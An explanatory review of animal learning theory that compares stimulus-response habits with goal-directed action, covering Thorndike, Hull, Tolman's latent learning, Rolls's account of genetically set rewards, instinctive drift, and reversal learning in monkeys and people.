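# Reward and punishment as goals for action, compared with stimulus-response habits

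## Two ways a reward can change what an animal does

In psychology and neuroscience, a reward is anything an animal will work to obtain, and a punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid. Food, warmth and company are common rewards, and pain is the most familiar punisher. Both change what animals do, but psychologists have argued since the early twentieth century about what an animal has learned by the end of training.

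The standard laboratory case is a hungry rat in a chamber with a lever in the wall. When the rat presses the lever, a food pellet drops into a tray. The first presses are accidental, but after enough pellets the rat goes promptly to the lever and presses it repeatedly. There are two main explanations for this change.

The habit explanation is that each pellet strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that seeing the lever now triggers the press. The pellets had their effect during training, and the rat need not have stored anything about them. The goal explanation is that the rat learned that pressing yields pellets, and it presses because it wants one. If the rat also knew that pulling a chain produced pellets, it could pull the chain instead.

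### The basic terms

The definitions of reward and punisher above come from *A biased activation theory of the cognitive and attentional modulation of emotion* (Rolls, 2013). Rolls also gives a stricter definition, in which an instrumental reinforcer is a stimulus that changes the future probability of a response when the stimulus's arrival, ending or omission depends on that response. This covers the end of pain as well as the arrival of a food pellet.

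An animal does not have to learn the value of a primary reinforcer, such as the taste of food to a hungry rat. A secondary reinforcer gets its value by association with a primary one. The click of the pellet dispenser has no value to a new rat, but it becomes a secondary reinforcer once it has preceded food often enough. Rolls calls this process stimulus-reinforcer learning. It gives the click a value but does not determine what the rat does in response.

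Psychologists also distinguish two training procedures. Moors's *The Integrated Theory of Emotional Behavior Follows a Radically Goal-directed Approach* describes Pavlovian conditioning as pairing a stimulus that has no effect of its own, such as a tone, with one that already elicits a response, such as food. After enough pairings, the tone alone elicits a response. The food arrives whatever the animal does, whereas in instrumental conditioning the outcome depends on the animal's behaviour, as the pellet depends on the press.

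### Thorndike and Hull: the pellet strengthens a link

The habit explanation goes back to Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who studied how cats learned to escape from latched "puzzle boxes". His *Animal Intelligence* (1911) set out the law of effect. Of the responses an animal makes to a situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, and so more likely when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection in the same way, and greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a greater change. Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve, so an observer can apply the law by watching behaviour, without knowing how the animal feels.

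On this view, timing matters a great deal. Thorndike asked his readers to imagine four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button. He predicted that the cat would learn to escape from the one-second box fastest and would almost certainly never learn to escape from the five-hundred-second box. He also held that an electric shock ten or twenty seconds after an act has little or no effect on it. Both claims fit a process that acts on whichever connection was active a moment earlier.

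*After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999) stresses that, for Thorndike, satisfaction was not part of the association the animal formed. It acted only as a catalyst that strengthened the bond between situation and response, and the animal did not come to expect anything. Thorndike also denied that the idea of a result can by itself produce an act. He argued that the law of effect and a law of exercise (repetition alone strengthens a connection) together explain all learning.

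He later took back part of this. Around 1930 he had blindfolded people draw hundreds of four-inch lines without telling them how they were doing. The law of exercise predicts that the lengths they drew most often at the start would become more frequent, but they did not. People who were told the true length after each attempt did improve. In other experiments, young chicks chose among three alleys. One led to a minute with other chicks and scattered grain, and the other two led to 30 seconds of confinement. Reward strengthened a choice, but confinement seemed to do little to weaken one, and Thorndike withdrew the half of the law of effect that concerns discomfort.

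That withdrawal rested on poor evidence. Half a minute alone is a mild punishment compared with a minute of food and company. Thorndike's son Robert, who ran many of the trials, recalled that chicks often would not enter any alley just after a punishment, and the scoring left those trials out. Hearst adds that the effect of punishment later turned out to depend on its severity.

Thorndike thought his best evidence for automatic strengthening was the "spread of effect". People guessed a number for each word on a list, and the experimenter called one guess right and the guesses around it wrong. On later rounds, the closer a wrong guess had been to the right one in the list, the more often people repeated it. People had no reason to repeat wrong guesses, so Thorndike inferred that the reward had automatically strengthened neighbouring bonds. According to Hearst, later results support the effect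 only for words just after the rewarded one, and researchers now usually attribute it to the similarity of neighbouring positions in the list.

Clark Hull, at Yale, tried to make the habit explanation exact. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, a memoir of the period, describes his aim as predicting the probability of each response on each trial from a few quantities, each of which he tied to observable events. In simplified form, his later theory has them multiply:

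tendency to respond = habit strength × drive × incentive

Habit strength is the strength of the bond between stimulus and response, and it grows with rewarded practice. Drive rises with hunger, and incentive rises with the size of the reward. A rat that has just eaten does not press the lever much because its drive is low, although the bond is intact.

### Tolman: the rat learns what leads to what

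Dolan and Dayan (2013) recount in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that theorists of this school often compared the brain to a telephone switchboard connecting incoming signals to outgoing movements. Edward Tolman, of the University of California, thought this picture was far too simple. He held that a rat in a maze learns about the maze, including where each path leads and what it will find there, and he called this knowledge a cognitive map. The goal explanation applies his position to the lever.

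Words such as "wants" and "expects" need some care here. Tolman became the leading opponent of stimulus-response theory with his 1932 book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, but he had begun as a behaviourist repairing behaviourism from within. *Ambivalent Tolman* (2026) argues that reading his early talk of purpose and expectation in the sense of present-day cognitive psychology is anachronistic, although his ambiguous prose invited that reading.

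Tolman's best-known evidence is an experiment he published with C. H. Honzik in 1930. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with blind alleys and doors that stopped the rats from retracing their steps. One group found food at the end of every run, another never found food, and the third found food only from day 11 onwards.

The always-fed rats made steadily fewer errors. The never-fed rats improved only slightly, and until day 11 the late-fed rats did no better than the never-fed rats. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows that the late-fed rats improved sharply on day 12, after a single meal in the maze. They soon matched the always-fed rats and, as Ormrod (2008) points out, even surpassed them.

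The error counts are less certain than the order of the groups. A University of Central Florida textbook gives about 30 wrong turns for each group's first run, based on the graph. On the same scale, the never-fed rats were still above 15 at around trials 13 to 15, when the late-fed rats had caught up with the always-fed ones. But Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* reproduces the graph with a scale from 0 to 30, labeled as average time multiplied by a constant of 5. If that label is right, the graph measures time rather than wrong turns. Either way, it shows a sudden drop after the first meal.

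This drop was a problem for the habit explanation. If food builds the links, the rats should have formed none in ten days without it. On day 11, the late-fed rats should have performed as the always-fed rats did on day 1, then improved just as gradually. Instead, the drop took only about one meal. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned the maze while wandering through it, but had no reason to show this until there was food to reach. He called this latent learning. In his view, food affects performance (whether the rat uses what it knows), but learning can happen without it.

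The experiment did not settle the dispute. The never-fed rats also improved, so something other than food may have been rewarding them, perhaps release from the maze at the end of a run or avoiding blind alleys, which may be mildly unpleasant. A small reward of this kind could have built the links slowly over ten days. Under Hull's formula, the arrival of food would then raise incentive at once, and the existing links would produce much better running the next day.

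Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks from 1948 to 2004 and found that they widely ignored this ambiguity. He considers it wrong to say that the experiments prove reinforcement is unnecessary for learning, or that behavioural theories cannot explain the results.

Rats' first experience of a maze also affects their later learning. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) describes an older study by Karn and Munn, who varied what rats experienced in a maze before any food appeared there. Some rats only got used to confinement. Others explored for five days, and each of their trials ended when they reached the place where food would later be. These differences markedly affected how the rats learned once food arrived. This result fits poorly with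 the simplest version of Tolman's account, in which any free exploration builds a map of the maze, but it doesn't prove that hidden rewards caused the learning.

Tolman's larger claim about maps has held up less well. In the 1940s he and his colleagues trained 56 rats to reach food along a runway with several right-angled turns, then blocked that path to see whether the rats would take a direct route they had never used. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis of such experiments, reports poor replicability and little evidence of shortcuts. This result is compatible with the goal explanation of lever-pressing, which requires the rat to know that pressing yields pellets but not to have a map.

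### Two conditions for a goal-directed action

Later researchers turned Tolman's position into something narrower that they could test on a single action. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate a criterion that they had proposed five years earlier. An action deserves an explanation in terms of intentions only if there is experimental evidence that it comes from an instrumental belief and a desire, and that the two combine rationally. For the rat this amounts to two conditions:

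- The pressing depends on knowledge of what pressing causes. If pellets began to arrive just as often without a press, the rat should come to press less.
- The pressing depends on the current value of the pellet. If the rat no longer wants pellets, it should press less for them.

An action that meets both conditions is goal-directed. A habit is a response that a stimulus triggers whatever its outcome is now worth. Moors writes the habit as [S-R], a link from stimulus to response, and the goal-directed mechanism as [S:R-Ov]: in situation S, response R leads to outcome O, which has value v. The habit has no O and no v in it, so a change in either cannot reach the behaviour directly. Her example is an inborn tendency to flee from snakes, which makes a visitor to the zoo recoil from one behind glass. (Computer scientists draw a related line between model-free control, which relies on stored values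 or tendencies for actions, and model-based control, which works out what each action will lead to.)

Watching a trained rat press a lever does not show which account is right. When the rat is hungry, the lever works and the pellets are good, the rat would press if it had a strong stimulus-response link, and it would also press if it wanted pellets and knew that pressing delivers them. Small variations do not help much, because both accounts can explain the results. Pressing gets faster with practice, either because the link grows stronger or because the rat becomes surer of the result. A rat that has eaten its fill presses less, which Hull can attribute to low drive and Tolman to the pellet being worth less to the rat. If the experimenter disconnects the dispenser, the rat gradually stops pressing, either because the link weakens without reward or because the rat learns that pressing no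 longer works.

Heyes and Dickinson give a general reason for the difficulty. Evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, where behaviour will look rational even with no belief or desire behind it. An observer can tell whether beliefs and desires are involved only where the usual arrangements no longer hold. Heyes and Dickinson illustrate this with a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food, and pecked at it, apparently to get the food. The experimenters then changed the rule so that a peck cancelled the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking as the stimulus ceased to signal food. Once it stopped, food followed the stimulus again, which restarted the pecking. The bird went through two full cycles of this in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it knew what pecking caused, it would have learned to hold back.

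The pigeon example may make a negative result look more conclusive than it is. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, since one can always revise a background assumption instead. Heyes and Dickinson accept the point. If behaviour doesn't change, the action may be a habit, or the experimenter may have failed to change what the animal believes or wants. They still insist on tests, because people attribute beliefs and desires so readily that they could do so even to sunflowers turning towards the light.

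The usual test for the rat at the lever is outcome devaluation. After training, the experimenter makes the pellet less valuable, for instance by pairing it with illness, and then measures whether the rat still presses the lever when no pellets arrive.

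## Sweetness and pain as goals set by genes

Outcome devaluation takes away a value that the food pellet already had. A hungry rat likes the taste of food without learning to, and the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, traces this liking to genes. He proposes that genes specify which outcomes are rewarding or punishing, and that the animal learns whatever actions obtain the rewards and avoid the punishers. On this account, a rat inherits its liking for food but has to learn to press a lever to get it.

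Rolls suggests that there are on the order of 100 primary reinforcers, with different genes behind each. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) lists candidates, including pain, grooming, sleep, play, reputation and solving an intellectual problem. Sweetness is a reward for an animal short of energy, and saltiness for one short of salt. Bitterness is a punisher because it can indicate poison. Some entries are guesses. For example, Rolls puts a question mark after his suggestion that flowers are rewarding because they might indicate fruit later in the season. He also accepts that some items may be secondary reinforcers, so the figure of 100 is a rough estimate rather than a count of identified genes.

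Genes do not have to supply a separate reward for every need. An animal that lacks a particular vitamin may well ignore a food containing it at first. If it eats the food and its condition later improves, it associates the improvement with the flavour and chooses that food in future. Rolls thinks social rewards may work similarly, with a few general ones, such as acceptance by a group, giving value to many others by association.

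### From the taste of food to the press of a lever

Learning to obtain a reward has two stages in this theory. The first, stimulus-reinforcer learning, gives value to the sight of a pellet or the click of the dispenser, and can happen in a single trial. In Rolls's example, an animal puts an unfamiliar object in its mouth, finds it sweet, and so reaches for it the next time. If the object later tastes of salt, a monkey or a person soon stops reaching for it and may push it away. Rolls thinks that rodents cannot reverse this kind of learning so quickly.

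In the second stage, action-outcome learning, the animal learns how to get what it now values. This can be much slower than the first stage, because the animal may have to try one movement after another, as the rat does before it first hits the lever. Learning is faster if the animal already knows an action that has worked for something else. For example, a rat that has pressed a lever for water can try pressing one for food.

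Rolls also has a test for whether an animal is free to choose its action. If a rat can be trained either to raise its tail for food or to lower it, no fixed link connects the sight of food to one of these movements. This rules out an inborn response but not a habit, since a pellet could strengthen either movement in the way Thorndike described. To detect habits, Rolls uses devaluation, for example by letting the rat eat its fill of the food.

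### Why genes would specify goals

Genes could instead specify responses. Chickens, for example, peck at small grains without having to learn that pecking leads to food. In *Emotion and decision-making explained*, Rolls (2014) accepts that this works well for a few responses to a few stimuli, but argues that it would be a poor way to build a whole animal. Specifying responses takes more genetic information, with more opportunities for error, and leaves the animal less able to cope when its environment changes.

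A made-up example shows when the first reason holds. Suppose an animal has 100 goals, each of which it may have to pursue in 50 kinds of situation. Genes that specified a response for every case would need 5,000 entries, whereas genes that specified only the goals would need 100. However, an animal with goals also needs a brain that can learn. Building that brain takes genetic information, and the animal will waste time and make dangerous mistakes while learning. For one goal in one situation, such as eating grain off the ground, a fixed response is probably better. The advantage of goals grows with the number of situations, but Rolls argues that they save genetic information without measuring how much. Genes also do not work like entries in a list, so this count is only a rough guide.

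Lever pressing illustrates the second reason. Rats readily learn to press levers for food, although natural selection cannot have given them a response to levers, because their ancestors never encountered any.

Both of Rolls's reasons favour learning from rewards over inborn responses, but neither shows whether the animal learns goals or habits. An animal that learned only habits would also start with rewards set by its genes, and it could also learn to press a lever, as Thorndike thought his cats had learned to open their boxes.

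Rolls makes a separate argument against relying on habits. Once the first stage has given a stimulus its value, the animal can use any suitable action it knows to get it, whereas a habit learner needs rewarded practice with each response. The animal can also compare several rewards before it acts. Rolls holds that evolution has scaled rewards so that they can compete, and that hunger raises the value of food and dehydration raises the value of water. A thirsty rat can then leave the lever for the water spout without new training.

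### Emotions and the control of action

Rolls uses the same goals to define emotion, as a state that occurs when an instrumental reinforcer arrives, ends or fails to arrive. Praise or a pleasant touch can produce happiness, and the sound of a fast-approaching bus can produce fear. When an expected reward does not come, people feel frustrated or angry if they can do something about it, and sad if they cannot. When pain ends, they feel relief. Different reinforcers produce different states, so missing out on ice cream feels different from missing out on a hug.

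Motivation, by contrast, belongs to the time before the outcome. Rolls illustrates this with a gamble in which an animal has a 0.5 chance of getting fruit juice, which has a value of 1:

expected value = probability × outcome value = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The motivational state has a value of 0.5 while the animal waits. The emotional state afterwards has a value of 1 if the juice arrives and 0 if it does not. Rolls considers this arrangement efficient, because the genes that make sweetness worth working for also make it pleasant to receive.

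These states are useful because they last. In *Emotion and decision-making explained*, a reply to commentators on his book, Rolls (2015) argues that a state may be needed to link recognising a goal with acting to obtain it. A rat whose pellet fails to arrive can stay frustrated long enough to try something else. Reflexes need no such state, and neither do conditioned responses such as salivating at the sound of a bell. Rolls therefore thinks psychologists were wrong to treat conditioned freezing as a model of human emotion. He also holds that the states behind goal-directed action need not be conscious.

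In the 2025 paper, Rolls restricts the definition further, counting these states as emotions only while the reward or punisher controls the behaviour as a goal. Once pressing a lever has become a habit, seeing the lever can trigger the press without any state in between. He adds that people and animals can carry out well-learned habits, including ones that avoid something unpleasant, with few signs of emotion such as a raised heart rate. On this definition, whether a rat pressing a lever is in an emotional state depends on whether it would stop if the pellet lost its value.

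The restriction makes sense for the moment before the press but is less convincing afterwards. Someone who drives to work by habit can still be angry to find the road closed. The missing reward seems to elicit an emotion even though a habit produced the behaviour, and Rolls's original definition covered this case. He says that emotions are typically much weaker once a habit has formed, rather than absent. It may be better to treat the fading of emotion as a prediction than to write it into the definition. Researchers could test that prediction by tracking heart rate and devaluation together over training.

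### Five routes from stimulus to behaviour

Habits and goal-directed actions are two of five routes by which, according to Rolls, a rewarding or punishing stimulus can produce behaviour:

- Reflexes run through the spinal cord and brainstem. An animal pulls its paw away from something painful without having to learn to.
- Conditioned responses depend on associations between stimuli, which form in the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. The click of the pellet dispenser can make a rat salivate or approach the food tray.
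- Habits run through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.
- Goal-directed actions depend on the orbitofrontal cortex for the value of the goal and on the anterior cingulate cortex for learning which action obtains it.
- Explicit reasoning uses brain systems for language and syntax to plan several steps ahead. A person can give up one reward now in order to get a better one later.

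Rolls believes that evolution added these routes one after another and left the older ones working. The same stimulus can therefore activate several of them at once, and they may produce conflicting responses. He bases this scheme mainly on monkeys and people. In *Evolution of the Emotional Brain* (Rolls, 2017), he argues that rodents may have nothing equivalent to most of the primate orbitofrontal cortex, so the brain regions named above may not have the same roles in rats.

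### Animals that mishandle their tokens

Rolls has given slightly different accounts of how freely an animal can choose its action. In *What are Emotional States, and Why Do We Have Them?* (2013), he claimed that animals can learn any action to obtain the goals their genes specify. A year later he wrote "almost any action". Some well-known failures of training suggest that the exceptions are important.

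Keller and Marian Breland ran a business in Arkansas that trained animals for displays, television and advertising. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes their attempt to teach a raccoon to put coins in a metal box for food. The raccoon easily learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time, although it never earned any food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

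The Brelands' pigs did better at first. Each pig had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for one reward, and initially did this quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months the pigs slowed down. A pig would drop the coin on the way, root at it with its snout, toss it in the air and root at it again. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet, and it was not earning enough to eat. The Brelands suspected that it was not hungry enough, but making it hungrier made the problem worse. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

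Chickens had a related problem when they had to peck plastic capsules off the end of a slide. They learned to do this with stationary capsules. Once the capsules began to roll towards them, at least 20% of the birds started dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor, which earned no reward.

The Brelands called this "instinctive drift" because each animal drifted towards the way its species normally gets or handles food. Pigs root for food, and the raccoon's rubbing resembled how raccoons may remove the shell from a crayfish.

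These failures are hard to explain under either account of lever-pressing. According to the habit explanation, food should have strengthened the quick delivery that came just before it, and rooting should have faded. According to the goal explanation, a hungry pig that knew how to get food should have kept doing so. The pigs had clearly learned the task, so inability doesn't explain the failures.

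The Brelands' evidence is informal. They give no counts for the pigs, describe only one raccoon, and chose their examples from a larger number of failures. But Boakes, Poli and colleagues (1978), in *A study of misbehavior*, found similar behavior in the laboratory. They trained rats to drop ball-bearings down a hole for food or water, and many of the rats were slow to let go and often tried to chew the balls first.

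Rolls's own list of routes suggests an explanation. A coin that regularly leads to food becomes a signal for food, through the same stimulus-reinforcer learning that gives the sight of a pellet its value. The coin can then elicit food-handling responses by the conditioned route, and these compete with the trained action. Greater hunger could strengthen the food-handling responses, which would fit what the Brelands saw.

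An experiment with newly hatched chicks supports one part of this explanation. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks so that they never approached or touched food themselves. The chicks still approached a lit key that had been paired with food, and made feeding movements at it. They did not do this when the key signalled sand. Reward could not have taught them to approach food, so they seem to have been born with the response as well as the goal.

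### Chicks that chase their food away

The approach response can be strong enough to keep an animal from its food. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. A motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 of the chicks it moved twice as far as they did. If such a chick starts at a distance *d* from the cup and walks a distance *x* towards it, the cup moves 2*x* further off, and the gap becomes:

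*d* + 2*x* − *x* = *d* + *x*

If the chick instead walks *x* away from the cup, the cup follows it and the gap shrinks to *d* − *x*. The chick can reach its food only by walking away from it. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so walking towards it worked but took longer than usual.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute in each to reach the cup. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the other half the chick's whole visible surroundings moved with it.

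| What moved | Trials on which chicks reached the cup by walking towards it | Trials on which chicks reached the cup by walking away |
|---|---|---|
| Cup only | 99% | 35% |
| Cup and surroundings | 94% | 22% |

Most of the chicks that had to walk away from the food cup to reach it spent their trials chasing it down the runway. When Hershberger switched the motor off for ten final trials, they reached the cup almost every time, so they were not too weak or confused to find food in general.

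Some of the chicks did learn the task, at least for a time. When only the cup moved, all but one at some point reached it four times in a row from the furthest starting position, by heading for a piece of shiny tape that marked the right place on the wall. As they became more skilled, they began turning towards the cup too early, which sent it away again, and their performance declined. One chick in the harder condition also learned to reach the food. It sidestepped along the runway with its head up, watching the tape above the cup, and lowered its head to eat when the tape was straight in front of it. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials.

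Hershberger was testing a theory that animals act to bring about an intended perception. On this theory, a chick can choose to make the sight of food grow larger, but it cannot choose how to approach the food because its legs carry it forward automatically. The theory is close to Rolls's claim that genes set goals, but it also treats the means of reaching them as fixed. Like the pigeon's pecking, the chicks' walking fails the first of Heyes and Dickinson's conditions, because the chicks did not adapt it to its new effects. However, Hershberger's chicks were at most two weeks old and had spent most of their lives in small, dark cages, so the result may be weak evidence about adult animals with more experience of moving around.

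Rolls has a partial answer to such cases. He classes a fixed movement towards a stimulus, such as an organism swimming towards light, as a taxis, and reserves "reward" for something an animal will perform an arbitrary action to obtain. By this definition, his theory does not cover the chicks' walking. He also holds that primates usually make goal-directed choices, while fixed patterns such as pecking are more common in other animals.

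This protects the theory but narrows its scope. The Brelands' chickens pulled rubber loops for food, a clearly arbitrary action, and some of the same birds then mishandled their capsules. Food can evidently be a goal for one action and a trigger for another in the same animal. "Any action" should therefore read more like "any action that does not conflict with what the species innately does with food or with signals of food".

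Another possible defence is that the inborn responses are themselves rewarding. Rolls includes pecking by chickens and pigeons among his primary reinforcers, and rooting could be a similar reward for pigs. The pig would then have two goals and would sometimes prefer rooting to eating. But hunger should raise the value of food and make the pig more likely to use the piggy bank. The Brelands reported the opposite, which this defence can explain only if hunger also makes rooting more rewarding. Counting responses as rewards also loses some of the theory's advantage in simplicity, because genes would again be specifying particular movements.

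### A sweet taste without food

Even when an animal is free to choose its action, the goal its genes have set may not serve the need it evolved to meet. Sweetness is rewarding because, in the past, sweet things usually contained sugar. Hungry rats will also work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. A rat that presses a lever for saccharin may know what pressing produces and want that outcome, so its behaviour can be fully goal-directed even though the saccharin does not nourish it.

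This fits easily with Rolls's theory, which identifies the reward with the sensation rather than with the relief of hunger. He points out that a drop of food in the mouth is a powerful reward, whereas food placed directly in the stomach reduces hunger but has little rewarding effect. The rat works for the sweet taste, and hunger determines how rewarding that taste is.

Saccharin shows a limit to his argument about changing environments. An animal whose genes set its goals can adapt when food appears in new places or behind new obstacles, but its genes don't protect it when sweetness is no longer a sign of energy. Genes that set responses to sweetness wouldn't protect it either.

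Learning can correct some of these errors. Rolls notes that experience can rescale the values that genes set, as when an animal develops an aversion to a taste. The process that leads a vitamin-deficient animal to the right food might also teach a rat to prefer nourishing sweet foods over sweet foods that don't nourish it.

People can also reason about their goals. Rolls gives the examples of someone who decides against ice cream for the sake of their health, and of people who devote themselves to science or music instead of having children, even though this means not passing on their genes. He argues that reasoning and the goals set by genes can only coexist over generations if they have roughly equal influence on decisions, because people who reasoned their way out of reproducing too often would not pass on their genes. That conclusion seems too strong. Reasoning could control most of a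 person's decisions without making them less likely to pass on their genes, as long as it usually led to the same choices as the goals set by genes.

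## Monkeys that switch after a single unrewarded choice

Rolls bases his claim that monkeys can quickly give up a reward that has turned bad largely on his own experiments with macaques. In these, two pictures swap outcomes without warning, so that the one that used to lead to a sweet drink now leads to salt water. An experienced monkey can change its response to both pictures after a single mistake. Rolls argues that ordinary learning by association is too limited to explain this, and that the monkey must be following a rule.

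### Two pictures and a drinking tube

Rolls, Critchley and colleagues (1996), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Neurons*, describe a version of the task in which the monkey faces a screen, with a tube in front of its mouth:

1. A tone warns the monkey that a trial is starting. Half a second later, either a triangle or a square appears on the screen.
2. If the square appears, the monkey can lick the tube to get a sweet solution.
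3. If the triangle appears, licking the tube brings a drop of salt water, so the monkey should hold back.

Once the monkey responds correctly on more than 85% of trials, the experimenters swap the meanings of the pictures. Nothing on the screen marks the change, so the monkey finds out when it licks at the square and tastes salt.

Simon Thorpe, Rolls and Maddison published an earlier version in 1983, with fruit juice as the reward. Rolls and Deco (2016), in *Non-reward neural mechanisms in the orbitofrontal cortex*, reproduce a record from that study. After a swap, the monkey licked at the picture that had meant juice, and it got salt. On the next trial, it licked at the picture that had meant salt.

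Monkeys start to switch at once only after they have been through a number of swaps, an improvement psychologists call a reversal learning set. Even then, they do not always do so. The monkeys in the 1996 study took 14 trials on average to adjust to a swap. In one session, a monkey began licking at the triangle on the sixth trial after the swap and kept licking at the square until the eighth. When the same monkeys had to tell two smells apart instead of two pictures, they took 75 trials on average. Rolls and his co-authors suggest that links between smells and tastes are slow to change because an animal needs stable flavours to recognise its food.

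### Neurons that respond to a missing reward

While the monkeys worked, the experimenters recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. They followed 17 neurons that responded more to one picture than to the other. After the swap, 12 of them responded more to the other picture, four stopped responding differently to the two pictures, and one did not change. Only 7 of 28 smell neurons fully reversed.

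Some neurons' responses changed faster than the monkey's behaviour. In the session described above, one neuron's response to the square fell after a single salty lick, while the monkey made several more mistakes. In 23 of 30 comparisons, the neuron changed before the monkey or at about the same time. One would expect this order if the neurons helped to change the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that they did.

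Thorpe and his colleagues had also found a rarer type of neuron, about 3.5% of the orbitofrontal neurons they recorded, that fired when an expected reward failed to come. Some fired when the monkey licked and got nothing, and others when it got salt instead of juice. They did not respond when the monkey tasted salt from a dispenser it knew contained salt, so the taste alone did not make them fire. Rolls and Deco describe these "non-reward" neurons as signalling the difference between the reward the monkey expected and the one it got. Another laboratory, using different tasks, found similar responses in 10 of 140 neurons.

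One of these neurons was silent on most trials but fired on three trials when the monkey licked for juice and got salt. It kept firing for several seconds, sometimes until the next trial began, which is long enough to influence the monkey's next decision. The caption describes all three as the first trial after a swap, but the figure marks only two swaps, so one of these mistakes may have come later than that.

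Rolls and Deco built a computer model to show how such a signal could arise. It contains 1,000 simulated neurons, including one group for reward and another for non-reward. A picture that promises juice activates the reward group, which indirectly keeps the non-reward group from firing. If juice arrives, the reward group stays active. If no juice arrives, the reward group's activity gradually fades, which lets the non-reward group start firing. Salt can shut down the reward group directly, with the same result. The model shows that a fairly simple circuit could detect a missing reward, though the brain may do it differently.

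### Why the next choice needs a rule

Suppose the square has meant juice and the triangle has meant salt. After the swap, the monkey licks at the square and tastes salt, which gives it a reason to stop licking at the square. But it has learned nothing new about the triangle, and it tasted salt the last time it licked there too.

A monkey that relied only on what had followed each picture would therefore stop licking at the square and still not lick at the triangle. It might avoid licking at the triangle for a long time, because it cannot taste the juice without licking. If it licks at the triangle on the next trial, it must be using what happened with the square.

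This requires a rule such as "only one picture is good at a time, so if the good one brings salt, switch to the other". The monkey also has to remember which picture is currently good, because the pictures look the same before and after the swap. In the mechanism Rolls favours, one group of neurons stays active to hold the current rule in memory. The non-reward signal interrupts this activity and a competing group takes over, so the brain treats the other picture as the rewarding one.

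The argument is convincing against a learner that stores a separate value for each picture and changes it only after licking at that picture, but less so against habits in general. A practised monkey has been through many swaps, and each time it got juice for licking at the triangle soon after getting salt for licking at the square. Those rewards could have strengthened a link between licking and the whole situation, including the monkey's memory of the last few trials. That link would still be a habit, though with an unusually complicated stimulus. Thorndike would also have expected monkeys to need many swaps before they could switch quickly.

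The immediate switch therefore shows that the monkey keeps track of which picture is good. It would take a devaluation test to show whether the monkey licks because it currently wants juice.

### People playing for points

Rolls, Vatansever and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Rule-Based Reward Reversal and the Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex*, gave a similar task to graduate students in Shanghai while scanning their brains. The pictures were a triangle and an upside-down triangle, and the students pressed a button instead of licking a tube. They won 25 points for pressing when they saw the good picture and lost 25 for pressing when they saw the bad one. If they correctly held back from pressing for the bad picture, they still lost 5 points. The good and bad pictures switched every 8 to 12 trials. The experimenters did not explain the rules, so the students had to work them out in practice trials.

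The 21 students in the analysis went through 189 swaps. After 181 of them (96%), they responded correctly the next time they saw each picture. After the other eight, they needed two trials. The researchers had left out three people who did not perform well enough, so the 96% applies to people who had already mastered the task.

The scans showed more activity on swap trials than on ordinary winning trials in an outer part of the right orbitofrontal cortex (area 12) and in the neighbouring inferior frontal gyrus. An ordinary 5-point loss produced a much weaker response there. However, participants always lost 25 points on a swap trial, and only 9 of about 100 trials were swaps, so the extra activity could reflect a large or surprising loss as well as the need to switch.

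The students' success is also limited evidence about monkeys, which could be solving the task in a different way. Students can put the rule into words and repeat it silently, which would make an immediate switch easy, but monkeys don't have language.

### Learning from one bad meal

An animal can also learn quickly without a rule. In 1955 the American psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues let rats drink water sweetened with saccharin during a single exposure to gamma radiation, which makes rats ill. Afterwards the rats avoided saccharin, which they normally like. Later experiments showed that a rat can learn such an aversion even if the illness begins more than an hour after it drinks, a far longer delay than Thorndike thought possible for learning.

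Garcia's rats formed a new association from one pairing. They tasted saccharin and then felt ill, so they had directly experienced what followed that taste. The monkey has no such experience of the triangle when it switches. A rat would have behaved more like the monkey if, after one flavour made it ill, it had immediately started to prefer a second flavour that had previously made it ill.

The rats' fast learning was also selective. In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water in an apparatus that produced flashes and clicks whenever they drank. Some rats later became ill, and others received electric shocks. The rats that became ill avoided the flavour but not the flashes and clicks, and the shocked rats did the reverse. Rats seem to connect illness with tastes much more readily than with sights and sounds, which suggests that their fast learning about tastes is a specialised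 ability. Evolution may have favoured it because poisons usually enter the body through the mouth.

### Habits that form at once

Edwin Guthrie, an American psychologist of Hull's generation, held that a stimulus becomes fully linked to a response the first time the two occur together. If he was right, habits can form quickly, and fast learning need not involve goals. He thought skills improve gradually because each one consists of many small movements in many slightly different situations, and the learner has to link them one by one.

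Guthrie also argued that reward preserves the link between the lever and pressing rather than strengthening it. A pellet sends the rat off to the food tray, so pressing remains the last thing the rat did at the lever and no other movement can replace it. The rat could therefore acquire a complete habit from one press, without learning that pressing produces pellets.

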